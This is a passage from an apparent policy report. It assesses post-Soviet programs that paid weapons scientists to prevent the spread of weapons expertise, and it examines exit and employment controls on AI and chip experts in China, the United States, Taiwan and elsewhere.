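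The Nuclear Cities Initiative was the most ambitious program. Russia's ten closed nuclear cities had about 760,000 inhabitants, 122,000 of whom worked in the main nuclear enterprises, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). Russia wanted to shrink this complex and needed work for the people it would lay off. Under a September 1998 agreement, the United States offered business training, help finding investors, and small loans, but no direct pay for scientists.

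*Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) reports that the initiative was meant to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs within five to seven years for $550 million, or $11,000 to $18,000 a job. Congress doubted this was feasible. For 2000 it provided $7.5 million of the $30 million requested and limited the initiative to three cities. By the end of that year the initiative had spent $15.9 million, 70 percent of it in the United States. It ended in September 2006, after the agreement with Russia expired.

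### Income, contact or a new career

These programs had the same goal but relied on different ideas about why a scientist might sell weapons knowledge. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner distinguishes "engagement," joint research that provides a temporary income, from "redirection," a permanent job outside the weapons complex. Engagement combines two ideas, since the income and the contact with foreigners could each matter without the other.

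If the danger is poverty, a temporary income may be enough. A scientist who can support a family has less reason to accept an offer from Tehran, and the temptation should pass when the economy recovers or the scientist retires. The daily grants suited this theory because the centers could pay large numbers of people without first finding customers for their research. But a temporary grant gives little protection if it runs out while the economy is still weak.

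Contact with Western scientists was supposed to build loyalty and make the weapons experts' institutes more visible to foreigners. The National Research Council believed that scientists with Western colleagues would be less likely to work for hostile governments. Joint projects also let foreigners into institutes they would otherwise never have entered. The State Department told the U.S. Senate that its work with former Soviet bioweapons scientists had increased American access. However, the Russian security services could see this openness as espionage.

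A permanent civilian job would make the scientist independent of both foreign grants and the weapons institute, but it was much harder to provide. Russian industry had little money for new technology, and few weapons scientists had ever needed to find a customer. The National Research Council found that their usual attitude was closer to "We have a product, so you should buy it" than to asking what customers wanted.

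The theories also implied funding different people. Weiner points out that redirection should have focused on older Soviet-era experts, whose pay had collapsed and whose skills didn't suit the new economy. Engagement worked at least as well with younger scientists who liked foreign collaboration and expected to stay at their institutes. A grant that helped a scientist stay at a weapons institute could also help the institute survive, but the Nuclear Cities Initiative was meant to help Russia shrink its weapons complex. American reviewers considered this conflict when they chose ISTC projects, but they had no general solution.

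In Weiner's account, the ISTC, the STCU and IPP all alternated between the two aims, and kept returning to engagement because it was easier and produced impressive numbers for Congress. A program could report engaging tens of thousands of scientists, but creating at most a few thousand new jobs.

### Iraq and Libya

The United States took the same approach to Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Jaffe reported in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* that the State Department would spend at least $22 million on peaceful research by Iraqi weapons scientists, to keep them in the country. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological weapons, estimated that more than a thousand Iraqis with doctorates had weapons training.

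In 2004 IPP, later renamed Global Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, also began to support scientists in Iraq and in Libya, which had just given up its weapons programs. GAO saw the expansion partly as a way for IPP to stay relevant when Russia no longer needed it, and said that Congress had given no clear mandate to expand. The efforts in Iraq and Libya were small compared with those for Soviet scientists. The State Department's total budget for preventing the spread of weapons expertise, in all countries, was between $52 million and $56 million a year from 2007 to 2009, according to *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*.

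### Why Russia left

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) quotes Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington who had negotiated the center's creation, as saying "the mission has been accomplished." By then Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves, its government increasingly found foreign aid embarrassing, and most of the Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died.

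Russian officials had also long complained about the center's tax-free status and worried that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, much as members of parliament had in 1993. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, told the Moscow Times that the FBI had similar fears about scientists letting secrets slip, but that Russia took the risk more seriously.

Commercial interests had changed too. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which had housed the center and coordinated Russia's part in it, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to sell reactors abroad. WMD Junction adds that Russian scientists, who mostly liked the ISTC, no longer had the political influence to save it. These reasons are compatible, but the improved economy probably mattered most, because it meant Russia could afford to act on the others.

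The center had 355 Russian projects under way, worth about $155 million. In June 2011, Russia agreed to let the funded projects finish and said it would leave the center by 2015.

### The centers today

The remaining members signed a new agreement in 2015, and the ISTC is now based in Astana, Kazakhstan. The new agreement contains much more about terrorists and other non-state actors than the old one. The center has largely moved from paying former Soviet weapons experts to supporting training and research on the safe handling of dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear materials, mostly in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

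The STCU is still in Kyiv and does similar work in Ukraine and several other former Soviet republics. Since 2022 it has also supported Ukrainian scientists whose work the Russian invasion disrupted. In January 2026 the United States, which had paid for most of the center's early projects, announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the STCU.

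## Did the science centers prevent the spread of weapons expertise?

Nobody can count the sales of weapons knowledge that grants to scientists prevented, and a lack of known sales proves little, since most of the scientists might have refused foreign offers anyway. ISTC officials admitted this difficulty to Parrish and Robinson but believed the center had changed the atmosphere among weapons scientists. GAO (2001) told Congress that the State and Energy Departments would have trouble showing conclusively that their programs prevented the spread of expertise.

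The sales that did happen are hard to count too. A scientist who helps a foreign weapons program has reason to hide it, and so does the government that hired him. Ideally, researchers would compare the rate of sales among grant holders with the rate among similar scientists without grants. No one has those figures, so researchers have relied on what scientists said they would do, on a different grant program whose rules made it easier to study, and on the cases that became public.

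### What scientists said they would do

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by the sociologist Theodore Gerber and Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore. The State Department sponsored it to find out whether the ISTC was working. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that a fifth of the participants said they would consider working in a "rogue" state.

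*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) reports a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists, whom a Russian firm interviewed between November 2002 and January 2003. The sample came from 20 institutes and university departments near large cities, all of which had received some ISTC money. Gerber and Ball drew grant recipients and unsuccessful applicants from the ISTC's lists, and the interviewers used personnel records to pick a random group who had never applied. This overrepresented ISTC applicants, so Gerber and Ball weighted the answers to correct for it.

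Only 52 of the scientists the interviewers contacted refused to take part, but the interviewers also had to replace 130 people who were working abroad or somewhere distant. The survey, which measured scientists' willingness to leave, therefore missed many who had already left.

The survey also largely missed the weapons complex. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. In 2004 Ball and Gerber did get 600 interviews at closed biological institutes, but only by using the institutes' own employees as interviewers, who probably knew some of the people they questioned. Gerber and Ball left those interviews out of their 2008 analysis. The 602 scientists worked at open institutes that did both civilian and military research, although the summary of the 2005 article calls them weapons scientists.

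The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21 percent of all survey respondents were likely to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. A conference paper with the same title reported that Russian grants did not make scientists any less willing to go. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

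The difference between 12 and 25 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. About half of the respondents had Western grants, and with some 300 people in each group, the sampling error is about six points either way, before allowing for the survey weights. Selection is harder to rule out, because donors did not award grants at random. A scientist who could win a Western grant probably had better prospects in Moscow or the West, and so had less reason to consider working in Iran.

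The result for Russian grants partly answers this objection. If ability explained the whole difference, winners of Russian grants should also have been less willing to leave. However, Russian grants were usually small and brought no foreign contacts, so they may have attracted different applicants. Unsuccessful applicants for Western grants would be a better comparison group because they had tried for the same money, but the 25 percent figure combines them with the much larger number who never applied.

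Grant holders also had a motive to give a reassuring answer. The interviewers told everyone that the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid programs, and the ISTC had written to the institutes' directors to ask for their help. Someone hoping for another grant would be unlikely to admit an interest in working for North Korea.

A scientist who said yes in an interview would also not necessarily sell weapons secrets. The figures cover any work in a scientist's own field, so they count a biologist willing to teach in Damascus the same as one willing to make anthrax there. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to go as the others. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

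If Western grants caused the entire difference, every 100 grants changed about 13 answers. At the ISTC's average cost of roughly $11,000 per participant, that comes to about $85,000 for each scientist who stopped considering such a move. Only a fraction of the scientists willing to move would have gone, so the cost per departure prevented would be much higher. That could still be worth the money if the person knew how to build a bomb. But the survey can't show that the grants caused the difference, and its timing makes it a poor guide to the early 1990s, when scientists were most desperate.

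Before the results were public, a White House review of the State Department's program had nevertheless listed the survey as evidence that the program was needed.

### The Soros grants

A program run by the financier George Soros allows a much better test of cause and effect, though of a less relevant question. In 1993 his International Science Foundation gave $500, about a year's salary at the time, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. The foundation skipped the usual review so that it could distribute the money within months. Applicants needed a low income in 1992 and at least three papers published in qualifying journals since 1988. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research, but no one checked afterward whether they did.

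*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) uses the publication rule to estimate the grant's effect. Two Moscow physicists might be about the same age and each have two papers from 1992 and one older paper. If one's older paper appeared in 1988 and the other's in 1987, only the first qualified for the grant. Because the two are otherwise so similar, a later difference that appears across many such pairs is probably due to the grant.

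Scientists just above the cutoff were only 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just below it, because not everyone who qualified applied and Ganguli could not match every name to the records. Those just above the cutoff also published about 0.4 more papers between 1994 and 1997. If the grant accounts for that whole difference, it added about 2.6 papers for each scientist who received a grant because of the cutoff (0.4 ÷ 0.15). A fuller statistical model gives an increase of 1.9 papers, which still more than doubles the 1.7 that scientists just below the cutoff published. The grant also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50 percent. When Ganguli repeated the test around a false cutoff, where scientists on both sides had qualified, the difference disappeared.

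The results for emigration are much weaker. Ganguli found no significant effect for the whole sample. Among scientists in Moscow who kept publishing, the grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, perhaps because the embassies and the main international airport made leaving easier there. One significant result in part of a sample is weak evidence. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of its strongest applicants, which seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably by keeping them productive enough to get a job abroad. The summary of the published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), confirms the effects on publishing and on staying in science but makes no claim about emigration.

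Ganguli's work is strong evidence that a small payment could keep a poor scientist in research, but it provides very little evidence about the spread of weapons expertise. The recipients did basic research, and those who emigrated usually went to the United States, Israel or Europe. Ganguli identified emigrants by the addresses on their papers, so a physicist who joined a secret program in Iran and stopped publishing would count as having left science.

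Keeping weapons experts in science can both help and hurt nonproliferation. Weapons skills fade without practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, so a former bomb designer who runs a store for ten years becomes less useful to a foreign recruiter. A grant for civilian research may keep some of those skills fresh. But an expert who has lost his career may be more tempted by a foreign offer before his skills fade.

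### Did the money reach the right people?

A committee of the National Research Council judged the ISTC favorably in 1996. It visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. They were earning enough to stay in their jobs, and the committee thought they were less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States. The center had paid some salary to about 12,500 people, on average for half their time. At Arzamas-16, the nuclear design laboratory, some 50 projects supported about 1,200 scientists.

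The National Research Council committee concluded that the ISTC had met its primary objective of providing civilian work for weapons scientists. The committee could not show that this work stopped anyone from selling secrets, because it had no comparison group. It acknowledged that the ISTC could reduce the incentive to sell knowledge but could not by itself prevent determined espionage, and one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs could still do damage.

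By 2007 there was more reason to doubt that the money was going to the right people, at least in IPP, the Energy Department's separate program of joint projects with American companies. The department said the program had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO examined 97 projects that had complete payment records and had paid 6,453 people. More than half, 3,472, had not claimed any weapons experience on their payment forms, and they had received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. IPP guidance required at least 60 percent of each project's staff to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

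In 2007, GAO also found that 972 participants had been born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. Many of the institutes' officials worried about losing people to the United States and Western Europe, so U.S. taxpayers were partly paying to keep scientists from moving to the United States.

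The Energy Department often didn't know whom it was paying. It reviewed a list of 27 people for one project, but the project eventually paid 152. An official at an American laboratory was confident that another project supported former bioweapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited the institute, however, the project's Russian leader told them that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on such weapons. The department canceled the project that month.

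Some participants may have had weapons experience that they didn't report. Three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law prohibited asking scientists about their backgrounds. In one disputed case, the department said participants had been told not to discuss their weapons work, although the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare it on their payment forms. Officials at Lawrence Livermore defended paying younger people on the grounds that one generation can pass weapons expertise on to the next. Their point about tacit knowledge is reasonable, but it would justify supporting a weapons institute's recruits indefinitely.

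In its formal reply, the Energy Department accepted eight of GAO's 11 recommendations but called the report unbalanced, objecting that GAO had relied on a sample chosen by judgment and ignored improvements already under way. It also rejected the recommendation to reassess whether IPP was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO answered that the department's reviews, in 2004 and 2006, had covered all its programs for weapons scientists together, while the Nuclear Cities Initiative was still running alongside IPP.

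The department was right that GAO's 54 percent can't be applied to the whole program. But the sample was large enough that, even if everyone else IPP had paid was a weapons scientist, the 3,472 people would still be about a fifth of the total, unless many of them appeared on more than one project. The audit is good evidence of poor targeting in IPP's later years. It doesn't show that the program was useless in the 1990s, and many institute officials said the money was particularly helpful then.

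### The experts who helped other countries

A few weapons experts did go to work for the countries that worried the donors. In July 1998 Russia's security service admitted that two companies specializing in air-defense missiles had sent employees to Iran on false papers to evade travel restrictions. Chinese sources said that Ukrainian experts helped North Korea with a missile launch that August, and Russian sources said that Ukrainians were helping China put several warheads on one missile. Parrish and Robinson, who collected these cases, treat them as anecdotal. Russian and Chinese officials may also have preferred to blame Ukraine.

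The best-documented recruiting involved biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Iranian delegations that visited former Soviet bioweapons institutes, usually to propose scientific exchanges or business. Two Russian scientists said the Iranians had explicitly asked them to help make biological weapons. The visitors were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. They offered as much as $5,000 a month. Russian scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five of their colleagues had gone to Iran.

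ISTC grants paid $400 to $700 a month, so the center could never have outbid Iran. It could only make staying in Russia bearable for weapons scientists who already preferred to stay. According to Tucker, most weapons scientists preferred to stay because few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for more money.

Some scientists went looking for buyers. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, when he was desperate for work. The following year he offered them to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic on the Caspian Sea. He apparently received no reply from either. His story supports the donors' belief that poverty could make an expert willing to sell, but it also suggests that willing experts didn't always find a buyer.

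Grant holders may have helped foreign weapons programs too. According to a summary of GAO's 1999 audit of IPP, some of the scientists it paid had continued to assist weapons programs in Russia and other countries. Congress then barred IPP from funding anyone still developing chemical or biological weapons or missiles to deliver them. It also barred funding for any institute or scientist that had dealt with a "country of proliferation concern" over weapons of mass destruction. Enforcing such a ban requires knowing what scientists do outside their funded projects, and the donors generally didn't know.

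### Brain drain through training

By the late 1990s, experts who stayed at home and taught foreign students had become a separate concern. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training." Their main example is Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg, where the US government said Iranian students were learning missile technology. After repeated American protests, the Russian security service shut down the training program in July 1998.

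Training can spread know-how more widely than emigration. An engineer who moves to Iran may be cut off from his colleagues and equipment, while a professor who stays in St. Petersburg keeps both and can teach a new class every year. The students work beside experienced people, which is how tacit knowledge usually spreads, and then take that knowledge home to a country where they already speak the language. They may be beginners, but they can be valuable to a weapons program that has time to develop their skills.

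The science centers could do little about this. Their grants gave experts a reason to stay in Russia, but the professors had already stayed, and a scientist could receive a grant for part of the year and teach for the rest. The programs also paid little attention to technical universities. In September 1999, colleagues of Parrish and Robinson spoke to faculty at Bauman Moscow State Technical University and found that they understood little about nonproliferation. Western sources had accused that university, too, of training Iranian missile specialists. Parrish and Robinson recommended nonproliferation courses for students and staff, which would at least help people who hadn't thought about the problem.

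Experts could also help a foreign program from home, without meeting anyone. Tucker warned that some might be "moonlighting by modem," sending advice by e-mail or fax, or might sell documents describing how to make a weapon. He presented these as possibilities and had no confirmed case. Even a perfect record of who had left the country would not have shown this kind of help.

### Would the scientists have stayed anyway?

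The mass departure that Western governments feared in 1992 never came. Parrish and Robinson give the science centers and IPP at least part of the credit. But the centers were still small when the danger was greatest, and they reached some groups of experts late. In early 1999, only 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists receiving ISTC grants were biological weapons specialists. An American defense official told Tucker that about 300 scientists had emigrated from Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization that hid much of the Soviet bioweapons program. It had employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers, so only about one in 30 had left, some of them for the United States and Europe.

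By October 1999 the ISTC had registered 1,920 proposals and funded 835 of them. If its grants had been the main thing keeping weapons experts at home, unsuccessful applicants should have left in large numbers, but no one reported that they did. Some may have stayed because they hoped to get a grant later, in which case the center also influenced people it didn't pay.

Many scientists left their institutes, but most found other work in Russia. The number of research specialists in the former Soviet Union fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 1993, according to figures cited by the National Research Council, while only about 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector. Institute directors said they were losing many of their best people to ordinary commercial jobs. The emigration statistics were poor, but the difference would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

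In a RAND Corporation briefing, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) reject a simple supply-and-demand model in which poor scientists sell their expertise to rich buyers. They argue that barriers and disincentives kept the number of cases low. They also point out that technicians, retirees and administrative staff can have sensitive knowledge. Programs designed around senior scientists could easily overlook these people.

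### Income, contact and lasting jobs

The programs did provide an income to people who badly needed one. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself, partly out of shame that his staff had gone unpaid for five months. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) cites his death to show how bad conditions were, and finds that some weapons scientists depended mostly or entirely on American money at critical times. For some institutes, this money "meant the difference between life and death." But the aid was far from enough, since the ISTC had already been making grants for two years when Nechai died.

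There is also good evidence that the programs increased contact with foreigners. Weiner thinks they led the United States to work more closely with Russia than American leaders would otherwise have chosen, and that this benefited American security. Tucker reports that joint projects gave American scientists unprecedented access to laboratories that had been top secret. This access was especially useful in biology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and inspectors learn a lot from talking to the staff. However, Russia's military biological institutes stayed closed. There is also some evidence that the grants changed what scientists worked on. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 percent said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with nonmilitary uses.

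The programs mostly failed to move weapons scientists permanently into civilian work. The Energy Department claimed that IPP had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs, but it relied on good-faith reports from companies and institutes. GAO found that 898 of the jobs were part-time, so some of the people who held them may still have been doing weapons work. One Moscow institute had reported 350 jobs but could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. A project on thorium reactor fuel supposedly produced 510 jobs, but more than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and when GAO asked, no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

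Weiner puts most of the blame for this on Washington. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion on preventing the spread of Soviet weapons expertise between 1991 and 2008, but Congress never settled whether the money was defense spending or charity to a former enemy. Members repeatedly threatened to cut it or attach conditions, and program staff set their goals with those threats in mind. Weiner considers the departments a bigger problem. She argues that Defense, Energy and State each defined the task and measured success in ways that suited their own needs. She thinks they would have created too few jobs even with a bigger budget and full Russian cooperation.

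GAO's audit found that the Energy Department based its targets for IPP on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts at risk, and kept those targets after accepting in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000. GAO also found that the department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help. When IPP expanded to Libya, 97 percent of the money spent through May 2007 stayed at the Energy Department's own laboratories.

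However, Weiner's claim about what would have happened with full Russian cooperation is hard to test, and the Russian economy is a simpler explanation for much of the failure. Russian industry had little money for new technology, and the National Research Council noted that American experts doubted that even U.S. defense organizations could convert to civilian work. Better-run departments might have created more jobs and would surely have counted them more honestly, but the projects would still have lacked customers.

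No one has proven that the programs prevented any sale of weapons knowledge. They may still have been worth buying as insurance, since $1.2 billion over 17 years is about $70 million a year, and one capable bomb designer in the wrong place could do far more damage than that. But to work, they had to reach the scientists most likely to sell, and the donors had only a vague idea who those were. The donors could have found out more at little extra cost. The ISTC knew which scientists it had turned down, and a survey that followed both them and the grant holders for a few years would have come closer to measuring prevention than anything the donors did.

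## Can experts be stopped from leaving or working for rivals?

The science centers paid weapons experts to stay. Governments and employers can also forbid experts to travel, work for certain organizations, or use what they know in a new job. China has gone furthest in applying such rules to AI staff. Other governments already restrict chip engineers, former spies and retired fighter pilots, and some AI companies use contracts and lawsuits to impose similar limits.

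### China's travel approvals

Exit controls require people to get permission before they travel or work abroad. China has long applied them to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that government agencies had begun requiring AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad. Those affected include start-up founders, researchers and executives. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

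All of this comes from anonymous sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and no one has published the list or its criteria, so the number of people on it is unknown. The account is plausible because it continues a trend. Some engineers already had to report foreign trips, though they did not need approval for them, and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the officials feared that travelers might leak technical information, sell valuable technology to American companies, or be detained as bargaining chips.

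Bloomberg's sources said in September that the controls had spread to relatives. According to 黃's summary of the story in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval for even a short trip, although it is unclear whether this applies to every restricted person's family. Two of the sources said that agencies had told several specialists about the new requirement, and Beijing reportedly plans to lengthen the list, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The purpose may be to make sure that researchers who are allowed to travel come back, since they are less likely to take a job abroad if their family is still in China.

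It is also unclear who enforces the rule. The Next Web says top engineers have to hand their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance. It attributes this to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's May article mentions the practice only at state-owned companies. If private employers do hold passports, a researcher who wants to travel may have no official decision to appeal.

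### What China has published

China has also issued two regulations that bear on experts' movement, and their texts are public. Neither contains the approval system that Bloomberg described.

China's regulation on outbound investment, State Council Order 837, took effect on July 1, 2026. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates Article 13 as barring investors from transferring prohibited technology abroad by sending technical staff, arranging for people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders or organizing training. Investors need a license to transfer restricted technology in these ways. The article applies only to activity connected with an investment, but "investors" include individuals living in China. An engineer who puts money into a start-up in Singapore and then advises its staff may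 therefore be covered, but one who only takes a job there probably isn't.

Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, points out that Order 837 combines existing duties rather than creating a new export approval system. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding those duties by presenting a technology transfer as an investment. Beijing was worried about deals like Meta's $2 billion agreement to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. In April 2026, Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that they also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

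The second regulation, Order 841, took effect on September 15 and covers exit and entry. Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may forbid a citizen to leave the country if that person has broken export-control, technology-transfer or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no time limit on these bans, although bans for crimes committed abroad last from six months to three years. The department must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about frontier AI could easily fall under that exception.

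Lawyers disagree about when Article 4 of Order 841 allows exit bans. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that it requires an actual violation and that officials may not stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese trade-security organization, treats it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific law. The wording favors Song and Guan's reading. But China's older exit and entry law already lets State Council departments ban travel by anyone they think may endanger national security, so the narrower reading protects an AI researcher less than it seems to.

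Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how China uses its "wide remit", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Whether a researcher has broken a technology-transfer rule depends on which technologies are controlled. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export catalog, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft excludes anything already public through papers or open-source releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban all exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.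 If the draft becomes final, a DeepSeek engineer could still explain the R1 paper abroad, but she might break the law by describing an unpublished method there, even in private conversation.

Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer, and to review the position of employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. A cautious company may respond by refusing trips that the government would have allowed.

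### What can an exit control achieve?

No one has measured what China's controls have done. They probably stop some established researchers from moving abroad, since the border police can check a name against a list and most people won't risk prison for a better job. But nearly all the Chinese researchers in American labs left as students, before any official would have considered them important. A list of proven experts misses people like them, and it gives ambitious students a reason to leave early. Bloomberg makes the same point about engineers who want an international career.

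Controls on leaving also affect researchers abroad who are deciding whether to return. Suppose a hypothetical country loses 20 senior researchers a year and gains 60 returnees. Stopping every departure would leave it worse off if more than a third of the returnees stayed away for fear that they could never leave again. Some of China's most important founders, such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, are returnees. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's count of AI researchers, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

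Alexander Yen, an international relations researcher at Oxford, thinks would-be returnees should take the risk seriously. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who went home after 1949 to work on China's weapons programs and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. Yen argues that Western countries became scientific hubs partly because people were free to leave, and that copying Beijing would destroy this advantage.

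China's leading developers also release many of their models' weights, which gives away much of what a foreign recruiter might want. The controls can protect only what is still secret, such as data recipes and failed experiments.

### Rules about whom an expert may work for

A government can instead let experts travel but forbid them to help particular employers. Several democracies already do this, though mostly for people outside AI.

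| Rule | Whom it covers | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "US persons" rule, 2022 | Citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone else in the United States | Supporting advanced chip production in China | As long as the person has that status or is in the country |
| US intelligence law, 2022 | People who held sensitive intelligence posts | Working for foreign governments | 30 months, or permanently for China, Russia and a few others |
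| Australian military secrets law, 2024 | Former military personnel and some defense staff | Working for most foreign governments and militaries | Depends on the former job |
| Taiwanese law, amended in 2022 | People working on key technologies with substantial state funding | Travel to mainland China | Normally until three years after they leave the work |
| South Korean law on strategic industries, 2022 | Designated specialists who agree to it | Moving to a foreign competitor | As set in the contract |

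The US-persons rule, part of the October 2022 chip controls, requires Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if no American product or secret is involved. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC asked Americans in important technical positions to leave.

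The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them stayed, contrary to a widely shared Twitter thread claiming that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, continued to run it. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen, although earlier reports had listed him as an American. The company's revenue nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, partly because Chinese customers could no longer buy all the foreign equipment they wanted.

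The rule therefore clearly changed where people worked, but its effect on Chinese capability is hard to separate from that of the equipment controls announced on the same day. It also makes the people it covers choose between their job and their nationality. Someone like Yin, with a company and a career in China, may choose the job, in which case the United States loses whatever influence it had over him.

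No comparable rule covers frontier AI in general. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that Americans may need a license to support the training of AI models that they know are meant for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. The warning does not normally cover an American who helps a Chinese company train an ordinary chatbot. A broader rule would be simple to write, but it would stop applying to many of the people Washington worries about as soon as they went home, because Chinese citizens without green cards count as US persons only while they are in the United States.

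The law on intelligence staff followed a 2019 Reuters report that former employees of the US National Security Agency had hacked the phones of activists and foreign officials for the United Arab Emirates, many while working for DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Three of the men agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors had to rely on hacking and export-control laws because taking a job with a foreign government was not in itself a crime. The new law also requires former intelligence officers to report such work every year for five years, which gives the government a chance to notice problems early.

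Australia passed its law after reports that a South African flight school had hired Western military pilots to train Chinese ones. The law exempts work for close allies such as Britain and the United States and carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. It also covers other Australians who give certain kinds of military training to foreign forces. There is little public evidence yet of its effect on recruiting.

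Spies and officers know when they join that the state will limit what they do afterward. AI researchers at private companies have not agreed to such limits, and imposing them later would be harder to justify. But a government could make similar limits a condition of joining new classified projects or using a public computing cluster. Yen suggests cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reporting requirements for people trained at public expense.

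### Chip engineers in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have tried for longer than anyone to keep commercial engineers from helping foreign rivals, so their experience is probably the closest guide for AI.

Liang Mong-song, a senior research executive at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university and then joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then his non-compete period had long expired, and Samsung had already caught up with TSMC in an important generation of chips. In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which progressed from 28-nanometer to 7-nanometer chips within about five years. He was only partly responsible for that progress, because SMIC also had money, equipment and many other recruits from Taiwan. His career suggests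 that a court order can easily come too late to matter.

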